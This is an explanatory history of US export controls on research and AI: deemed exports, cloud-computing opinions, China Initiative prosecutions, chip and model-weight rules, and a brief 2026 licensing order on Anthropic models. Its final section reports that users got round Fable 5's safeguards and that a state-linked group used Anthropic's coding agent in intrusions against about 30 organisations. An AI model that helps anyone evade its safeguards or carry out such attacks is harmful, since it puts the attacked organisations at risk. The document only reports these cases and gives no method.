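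Universities objected at once, and two associations of research universities, the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) and the Association of American Universities, explained why in COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). Universities had assumed that using controlled equipment for fundamental research was exempt. If it was not, they would have to identify controlled equipment across campus, restrict access to it and check the nationality of everyone who worked with it. The control list included fermenters and satellite positioning equipment, and shops sold controlled equipment without these checks. The associations also warned that the change would force universities to discriminate against foreign staff and students.

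The bureau asked for public comments in March 2005 and received 311, almost all of them opposed to using country of birth. Some commenters pointed out that the Inspector General had found no illegal transfer of use technology in a federal laboratory, university or company. This was a reasonable objection to a costly new rule, but it did not show that such transfers were rare. The bureau did not inspect licence holders for compliance with their conditions, and many of the universities and laboratories the inspectors visited had never thought about the technology that goes with equipment.

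In May 2006 the bureau withdrew the proposals. It explained in the Federal Register (2006), the government's official gazette, that becoming a citizen or permanent resident shows a person's allegiance better than place of birth does. It also kept the word "and" in the definition of "use", which lists six activities. The definition dated from Cold War worries about reverse engineering, and the bureau reasoned that only someone who knew all six activities would know enough to copy or improve the equipment.

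The universities lost the larger argument. The bureau insisted that the results of fundamental research are free of control, but that conducting the research may require a licence if it involves releasing controlled technology. Some critics complained that this conflicted with NSDD-189. The bureau replied that the directive's exception for statutes covered the Export Administration Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The first had lapsed in 2001, and the president had kept the regulations in force under the second. The bureau was now using the exception that had troubled Lewis Branscomb in 1985 as its legal argument for controlling equipment manuals in university laboratories.

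### The advisory committee's alternative

The bureau also set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee to reconsider the whole system. Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and the members included university leaders, a chip-equipment executive and two former deputy directors at the Central Intelligence Agency. In December 2007, the committee concluded in its report that the system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose".

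The committee thought that most scientific and technical knowledge would reach America's enemies from other countries even if American controls worked perfectly. It found the control list far too broad, since it ran from police handcuffs to ordinary computers. It also said that two foreign colleagues could easily get round the definition of "use" by each learning three of its six activities and pooling their knowledge, without needing a licence.

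The government received roughly 700 to 1,060 licence applications a year and approved at least 84 per cent of them. In the five most recent years it rejected four, nine, six, four and one. Three companies filed 54 per cent of recent applications, which suggested to the committee that many organisations either did not know about the rule or had found ways to work without a licence. By 2006 only one deemed export case had gone to trial. John Reece Roth's conviction in 2008, the best-known of a professor for sharing data with foreign students, was under the separate rules on arms.

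Counting rejections understates the rule's effect, because approved licences usually limited what the foreign national could see, and some employers may have avoided hiring people who needed one. The numbers also don't show whether the rule was useful. The committee admitted that there was no definitive way to know whether a control had prevented a leak or kept out somebody who would have made an important discovery.

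It proposed building "high walls" around a small number of technologies with serious military uses and lifting controls on most others. Officials would first assess the foreign recipient's probable loyalty, then ask whether the information was classified and whether its military use was truly significant. A serious concern at any stage would normally lead to refusal. If there was none, knowledge readily available abroad and fundamental research would need no licence. Organisations with good security could qualify as "trusted entities" and make many of the remaining decisions themselves. The test of foreign availability resembled the Corson panel's fourth criterion.

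The plan was partly unfavourable to foreign researchers, because its loyalty assessment would have covered country of birth, previous countries of residence and past activities, which went further than the Inspector General had proposed. NFTC (2008), a trade association, reported that it and 11 other organisations had written to the secretary of commerce to question whether the recommendations were practical. The government did not adopt the central changes. The version of the regulation in force in 2025 still used a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and separated research results from the controlled technology that goes into them.

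The committee noted that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export control regimes with a licensing rule of this kind. Its allies relied largely on visas, or did not regulate intangible exports, though the European Union's dual-use regulation does cover some of them. It treats emailing controlled technology to someone outside the Union as an export, but ordinarily not explaining it to a foreign colleague within the Union. The student with the etching tool could thus probably read the manual in Munich without an export licence, although the university might need one to email it to Beijing. Britain draws a similar line, but it also controls transfers within the country when the sender knows that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad, and it screens many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they apply for visas.

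### The 2016 definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its main definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), mainly to make them clearer and closer to the State Department's arms rules. The new definition of fundamental research dropped the words "basic and applied", which agencies interpreted differently, and added mathematics. The bureau first suggested the term "non-proprietary research", but 20 commenters objected, most because they found it vague. The final definition instead covers research for which the researchers have not accepted proprietary or national security restrictions.

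The bureau also confirmed that posting information on a public website counts as publication. One commenter called this a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the material might stay up only briefly, but the bureau kept the provision. It dropped its proposed wording on teaching after 27 commenters warned that the wording could bring advanced university courses under control, and it went back to the existing exclusion for courses in a university's catalogue. The changes took effect on 1 September 2016. The law firm Holland & Knight (2016) told clients that the changes did not significantly alter the scope of the regulations.

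### Computing time as a service

In 2008 a company asked whether selling computing capacity to foreign customers over the internet was an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that this was a service, and that the EAR did not apply to it because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It also said that the provider was not the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines, and did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

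The opinion had several limits. A provider could still be exporting if it sent controlled software or an unpublished user manual to the customer. It needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Treasury sanctions might also forbid the service.

Some computers were exported on the condition that citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria not use them, even remotely. The bureau decided that this condition did not apply where a cloud service spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a customer was using. That reasoning did not cover a provider that assigned each user an identifiable machine.

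The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* lists a second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", from January 2011. It dealt with a cloud company's foreign employees, who might see customers' controlled data while running the system. The National Law Review explains that the bureau does not treat the provider as the exporter of that data, so the provider is not responsible for a deemed export when its employees have access to it. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) noted that the two opinions covered few situations and left the customer responsible for compliance. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found that the second opinion had settled matters no better than the first.

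The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning from computing capacity to programs. It considered a foreign customer who used software on an American server without downloading it, sending in data and receiving the processed results. The bureau found that this did not export software, but warned that it might export technology. The finding on software applied even to foreign government customers who would have needed a licence to download certain encryption software.

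Under these opinions, a university or public computing centre that gave a researcher abroad time on its machines was not ordinarily exporting anything. Sending the same researcher a controlled chip, controlled source code or an unpublished technical manual could require a licence. But advisory opinions answer particular requests based on the facts supplied, and these came from the bureau's licensing officials rather than from Congress or a court.

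## 2018 to 2026: prosecutions of academics and their effects

Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted about two dozen academics with links to China. It mostly accused them of hiding those links from universities, funding agencies or visa officers. Breaking the export rules can also be a crime, but few of the academics were charged with giving away controlled technology. The earlier prosecution of John Reece Roth is an example of such a charge.

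### Roth and the drone contract

Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and specialised in plasma, or electrically charged gas. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company he partly owned, to develop plasma devices for controlling small military drones in flight. Roth consulted on the project. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), he knew that this type of Pentagon funding came with export controls. He also signed a subcontract that acknowledged the controls and barred foreign nationals from the work.

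Roth nevertheless proposed two of his graduate students for the project, one American and one Chinese. The company tried to keep the Chinese student, Xin Dai, away from the controlled data, but Dai eventually received the weekly technical reports. Roth then wanted to replace Dai with an Iranian student. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any to China, where he was about to lecture. Roth went in May 2006 with a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop holding controlled files. Nobody opened the files there, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

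In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles without a licence. On appeal, he argued that the project had not yet put anything on a military aircraft. The Sixth Circuit held that the arms export rules cover every stage of a project to develop a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to show only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the official munitions list. He received 48 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, as JD Supra reported.

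Prosecutors did not have to prove that China or Iran gained anything from Roth's actions. They could point to a signed contract that excluded foreigners and to repeated warnings. The contract's terms also made it hard for Roth to argue that the project was fundamental research.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. FBI Director Christopher Wray warned that Beijing also used "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers and graduate students. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* reports that Wray told Congress in April 2021 that about 2,000 economic espionage investigations with a link to the Chinese government were open.

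Officials' main worry about campuses was talent programmes, through which Chinese government bodies recruit scientists working abroad. A Trump administration report of November 2020, as described by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, called academia "one of our most vulnerable sectors". It noted that the programmes offered high pay, prestigious titles and custom-built laboratories, but that joining one was not necessarily illegal.

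Sharing unclassified, publishable research was not illegal either, so prosecutors turned to two general criminal laws. One forbids knowingly making a false statement in a matter before a federal agency if the statement is material, meaning it could influence the agency's decision. The other, the wire fraud law, covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception. The department argued that a professor who hid a post in China and then won a federal grant had cheated the agency, even if nobody stole any technology. It saw such concealment as part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research.

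Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review traced this shift in a database they published in December 2021. They found that none of the cases the department announced in 2018 were about undisclosed academic ties, but about half of the new cases in 2020 were.

### Four professors

Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist, worked at the same university as Roth. He also had a contract with the Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. Congress bars NASA from spending money on collaboration "with China or any Chinese-owned company" without specific authorisation, and prosecutors said Hu had hidden the post to get NASA funding.

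Thomas (2021) explains in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* that the evidence of deception was weak. Hu had told contacts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory about his collaborations with Chinese institutions. Staff there and at the university removed mentions of these collaborations from his application because they would have broken NASA's rules. Some of the paperwork suggested that the ban did not apply to university staff or to fundamental research. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan, who had presided over Roth's trial, acquitted Hu of all charges. Varlan found no proof that Hu intended to deceive, and ruled that Hu had not deprived NASA of property because he had done the research it paid for.

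The FBI had opened the case in 2018 on suspicions of economic espionage that proved unfounded. The agent in charge admitted knowing little about how grants or university conflict-of-interest policies worked. Hu, a Canadian citizen, could not renew his permission to work after his arrest, and the university fired him. It later reinstated him, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*.

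The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineering professor at MIT, never reached trial. Police arrested him in January 2021 on charges that included concealing Chinese posts in a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. A department official later told prosecutors that the department did not believe Chen had to disclose the posts, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* explains that her office could no longer prove its case because of new information about whether the alleged omissions were material. A judge dismissed the charges on 20 January 2022, 371 days after the arrest, by Chen's count.

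MIT paid Chen's legal costs, and more than 170 of its professors signed a letter supporting him, but his research group still broke up and its postdoctoral researchers joined other groups. Thomas (2022) reports in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* that Chen turned down a deal that would not have required a guilty plea, because he feared it would not clear his name. He also said he was not eager to apply for federal money again.

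Of the three cases that collapsed, Franklin Tao's took the longest and had the strongest evidence of concealment. A visiting scholar, angry about an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and then made further accusations under other people's names. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), the FBI found no evidence of espionage but learned that Tao might have accepted a second full-time professorship at Fuzhou University.

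Tao had won a place in a Chinese government talent programme and spent months trying to set up a laboratory in Fuzhou. He asked a Kansas colleague how to divide his time between two universities, but said the other was in Germany. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of Kansas's annual form blank and certified that the form was complete. But prosecutors never produced a signed employment contract from Fuzhou.

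Prosecutors brought ten charges and dropped two before trial. In 2022 the jury acquitted Tao on four and convicted him on the other four. The trial judge then threw out the three fraud convictions because Tao had not schemed to deprive anyone of money or property. The judge sentenced him to time served and two years of supervised release for the remaining conviction, which was for the false statement on the university form.

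In July 2024 the appeal court reversed this last conviction as well, with one judge dissenting. The Energy Department and the NSF had approved their grants before Tao filled in the form, and neither was considering another proposal from him, so his statement could not have influenced a funding decision. The dissenting judge would have upheld the conviction because funders generally want to know about such commitments. Han reports that Tao, in his first public remarks after the ruling, counted 1,786 days of "fear and desperation" since his arrest.

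Charles Lieber, former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was the exception. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict him of lying about his enrolment in a Chinese talent programme, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. The American Institute of Physics noted that it was the China Initiative's first jury conviction of an academic. Prosecutors could rely on direct lies to federal investigators and on undeclared income, so they did not need to argue that an omission on a grant form was fraud.

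In April 2023, Lieber was sentenced to two days in jail (already served), six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution to the tax authorities. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. Report on Research Compliance (2022) records that Tao's lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, objected to people grouping his clients with Lieber.

### Counting the cases

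Published totals for the China Initiative vary because compilers counted different things. The Justice Department gave the lowest figures to the Los Angeles Times in September 2021. The legal news service Law360 compiled a broader tally. APA Justice, a group that campaigns against racial profiling of Asian American scientists, reproduces that tally in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. The MIT Technology Review database is broader still and includes hacking, smuggling and other offences.

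| Count, all from 2021 | What it covers | Cases | Outcomes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, academic cases | People at academic institutions | 12 | 4 convictions |
| Justice Department, theft cases | Economic espionage and trade secrets, outside universities | 16 | 4 convictions |
| Law360, via APA Justice | Academics and government scientists | 24 | 9 acquittals or dismissals |
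| MIT Technology Review | Everything linked to the Initiative | 77 | About a quarter of defendants convicted |

The department's 12 academic cases cannot have included every researcher charged. By then seven prosecutions of researchers had failed, which, with the four convictions, would leave only one of the 12 cases open. But at least five academics were still awaiting trial, including Chen, Tao and Lieber. The department most likely left out five Chinese visitors whom it had charged with hiding military ties on their visa applications, and whose cases it dropped in July 2021.

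APA Justice also found that the department had removed cases from its online list late that year, including Hu's and several others that had ended in dismissal. Counting from the revised list would give the department a higher success rate.

None of these figures is a final conviction rate, because many cases were still open in 2021 and some verdicts changed later. The government presented no evidence of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets in any of the four cases in which academics were convicted. Guo and her colleagues found that only 19 of their 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

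One of the visa cases involved research close to AI. Guan Lei, a computer science graduate student from China's National University of Defense Technology, was visiting the University of California, Los Angeles. Agents suspected him of belonging to the Chinese military and retrieved a hard drive from a dumpster. They could not prove espionage, so prosecutors charged him with visa fraud, false statements and destroying evidence. His supervisor told the FBI that Guan used public data sets, worked on no government-funded projects and wrote the most advanced code in the laboratory, so others had more reason to steal from him than he had to steal from them. Guan spent more than eight months in jail before the Justice Department dropped the case. By then, FBI analysts had advised that membership of the Chinese military's civilian service was a poor guide to whether someone was transferring technology.

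### Concealment and the theft at Google

Olsen (2022), the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Initiative in his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, but said he believed that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions. He cited Chinese theft of semiconductor technology and of seeds developed at great expense. He accepted, however, that grouping cases under the name of one country had made it look as if the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Scientists had also told him that the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere.

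Under Olsen, prosecutions of academics could continue, but his division would supervise them and weigh the evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security. If researchers voluntarily corrected earlier omissions, that would count against charging them. Those tests matched the weak points in the cases against Hu, Chen and Tao.

Some of the prosecuted academics had concealed information from the government. Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas admitted lying to investigators about Chinese patents that listed him as an inventor. According to *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022), the Texas A&M materials scientist Zhengdong Cheng pleaded guilty to making false statements to NASA. He agreed to a 13-month sentence, which he had already served, and repaid an $86,876 grant. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, was cleared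 of every grant-fraud charge but convicted of failing to report a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. The local US attorney told Physics World that Xiao had hidden more than $100,000 in the account.

Funding agencies found more cases than prosecutors did. By early 2022, nearly 100 researchers had resigned or lost their jobs after investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research. The NSF inspector general's investigations had led to 24 grant suspensions and 16 terminations. A funder needs to know about a second job because the applicant may not have time for the work, or somebody else may already be paying for it. But an agency can impose these penalties without the proof needed for a criminal conviction. Randy Katz, then vice chancellor for research at Berkeley, told lawmakers that a researcher he considered innocent had agreed to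 stop applying for grants for a while rather than displease the agency.

The clearest theft of AI technology happened at a company, Google, where Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, began copying confidential files in May 2022, around the time a Chinese start-up was recruiting him as its chief technology officer. He copied more than 2,000 pages over about a year, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described the design of Google's AI chips, the networking between them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding uploaded the files to a personal account and founded his own AI company in China while still employed by Google. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

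Ding's material was the kind of design and manufacturing know-how that the Bucy report had recommended protecting in 1976. It was proprietary, so policies on fundamental research had never covered it. Ding had legitimate access to it as an employee, so tighter rules on foreign students or visiting scholars would not have stopped him.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which the department called the first AI-related espionage conviction. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's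 application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China to reach an international level of computing power. Chhabria thought this suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He still let the charges go to trial.

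### Effects on scientists

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, reports the largest survey devoted to scientists of Chinese heritage. It covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. The last figure matters most for publicly funded research, which loses scientists who stop applying even if they stay in the country.

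Respondents chose whether to take part, and frightened or angry people may have been more likely to do so. The researchers also had no comparable survey from before 2018. A 2021 survey sponsored by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American advocacy organisation, did have a comparison group. About half of the researchers of Chinese descent reported fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with roughly 12 per cent of other researchers. Even among American citizens of Chinese descent, 40 per cent did.

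Physicists of all backgrounds changed their behaviour. In an American Physical Society survey that Thomas describes, nearly 20 per cent of respondents had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research security policies. More than three-quarters of them had withdrawn by choice and almost half on instruction, with some reporting both. A few respondents had stopped writing recommendation letters for students applying for jobs in China. No rule required them to stop, and they gave up ordinary professional contact that posed little security risk.

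Xie and his colleagues also tracked actual departures, using the affiliations listed on more than 200 million scientific papers. They counted 900 scientists of Chinese descent who moved from American to foreign institutions in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. By the end of the period, about two-thirds of those who left went to China. Departures were already increasing before the Initiative, as the number of Chinese scientists in America grew and Chinese universities offered better jobs. They rose faster after 2018, but publication records do not include the reasons for moving.

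In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues tracked the output of more than 100,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After the NIH began its investigations in 2018, the first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, especially when the researchers took the impact of the papers into account. Fields with more NIH money and more collaboration with China suffered larger declines. The comparison is stronger than a before-and-after count because it removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, such as general changes in funding.

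The studies of output and departures cannot isolate the effect of the prosecutions from that of the NIH inquiries, the visa rules or general hostility between the American and Chinese governments. They are better read as estimates of the effect of the whole change in climate. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported the Chinese military, and universities and funders tightened their own rules during the same years. The pandemic also closed laboratories everywhere, but China kept its borders nearly shut until January 2023, much longer than most countries, which would have hurt collaborations with China in particular.

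A few economists have measured the effect on research in China. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues used publication records to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before 2018. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of these researchers' papers and co-authors fell, and they moved towards more basic research. The fall in quality was larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

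This is some evidence that less collaboration slows a rival, and a supporter of restrictions could cite it. But the study measured the quality of published papers across science, most of which had nothing to do with weapons or other dangerous capabilities. The American co-authors also lost partners. The same pandemic and visa rules affected these researchers, so the study has much the same difficulty establishing causes as the American studies.

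### Attempts to revive the programme

Some members of Congress wanted to revive the Initiative. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to create a similar programme called the "CCP Initiative", after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass the bill. House appropriators tried again in 2025 by including instructions to the Justice Department in a report on its budget. Asian American groups and many academics opposed both efforts.

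Prosecutors could still charge academics without a special programme. In June 2025 they accused Yunqing Jian, a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, and her boyfriend of smuggling a fungus that damages wheat and other crops. Jian pleaded guilty in November to smuggling and making false statements. The court sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, and the government arranged to deport her. A prosecutor told the court he had no evidence of malicious intent. The charges concerned the undeclared import of a biological sample, so the case was closer to Roth's than to the disclosure cases, although Roth's involved exports.

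Prosecutors also continued to use false-statement charges outside universities. Bloomberg's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* (2026) reports that John Harold Rogers, a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve, received a three-year prison sentence in July 2026 for lying to investigators examining whether he had shared confidential data with Chinese operatives.

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Ding affair. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department acted under a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreign persons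 who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. It did not have to prove to a jury that anyone meant to help the Chinese government. The espionage charges had failed on that point two months earlier.

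## 2022 to 2026: export controls reach chips, model weights and model access

Until 2022, American export law affected AI research mainly through its controls on information, such as source code, manuals and unpublished designs. In October of that year, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. In January 2025, it added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its control list but never enforced the control. In June 2026, the department briefly treated the use of a model over the internet as an export.

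### The chip rules

Knowledge of how to train large models was hard to control because researchers had published much of it, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published information. Chips were easier to control because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a leading model.

The October 2022 rules required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and much of the equipment and technology for manufacturing them. In 1976, the Bucy report had recommended the opposite emphasis, with tight control of know-how and less effort on controlling product sales. But a company that knows how to train a large model still needs chips to do it. Making those chips requires closely guarded know-how, which the 2022 rules also covered.

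The original test was based on both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the strictest controls start at 4,800. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

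*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the expansion of export controls since 2022 as progressive but "in fits and starts". In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China.

The chip rules also left a large gap because they governed where chips went and who owned them, but not who used them remotely. The bureau's cloud computing opinions of 2009 to 2014 had treated remote use of a computer as a service outside the EAR, so a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in Malaysia or the United States.

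### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close part of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for favoured countries.

| Where the recipient had its headquarters | Advanced chips | Closed weights in category 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Usually no licence needed within these countries | No licence needed if the holder met security standards |
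| Most other countries, including Switzerland, India and Singapore | Approval likely, up to about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 | Refusal likely |
| China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Refusal likely | Refusal likely |

A government in the middle group could double its country's allowance by giving the United States security assurances. Buyers outside the embargoed countries and Macau could also import chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would have been enough for most university clusters.

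Category 4E091 was the first entry on the control list for AI models. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about 16 times the training compute of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier worked example. Published weights were exempt. If a developer published a model so capable that matching it would take more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to that larger amount. Restricting closed models below it would have achieved little, since anybody could download an equivalent. This rule built a version of the counterfactual share into the law, but it would have been hard to apply because two developers can need very different amounts of computing to reach the same ability, particularly if one of them distils a stronger model.

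Under the deemed export rule, giving a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory access to such weights would have counted as an export to China. The bureau avoided this by exempting permanent regular employees of any nationality at companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries. The exemption did not mention students, visiting scholars or outside collaborators. A university that received closed weights from a developer for a safety study might therefore have needed licences for some of its students. The fundamental research exclusion would not have helped, because it does not cover controlled technology that researchers receive to do their work.

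The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips, including fine-tuned versions. It included a warning to cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside the partner countries train a 4E091 model, the customer might then export the weights illegally and they might share responsibility. This gave cloud companies some reason to be careful about renting out computing power, although the rule did not treat the rental itself as an export.

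### The rule's legal status after May 2025

Legal writers disagree about when the rule ended. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that Trump "immediately rescinded" it on returning to office. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, dates the rescission to May 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing the rule.

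Mayer Brown's description is the accurate one up to November 2026. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement did not itself remove the rule, so the text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the rule and confirmed that the bureau had never enforced it.

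During those 18 months the control list contained a category for model weights, 4E091, that the government had promised not to enforce. Companies were also unsure about parts of the rule that only restated older guidance, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule deleted 4E091 but kept an exception for manufacturers of advanced chips. It also kept controls that apply worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology.

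### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress considered controlling rented computing more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and Mayer Brown reported that it was still pending on 30 June. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

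Lawyers have cited the bill as evidence that the bureau lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The inference is fair but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote does not determine what an existing statute means.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if it already had authority over remote access, three days after Anthropic announced two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use.

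At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports a deadline of 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

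Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The government does not have to publish such a letter or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to named Chinese customers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

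On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5, the version meant for the public, remained in place. The same day, another AI developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

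Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June. The order had lasted 18 days.

### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary of it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the fault allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the order as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's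 "recklessness". Another official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The government had reason to worry about AI and hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to target about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity* that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, although only a few intrusions succeeded. A preview of Anthropic's most advanced model later found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

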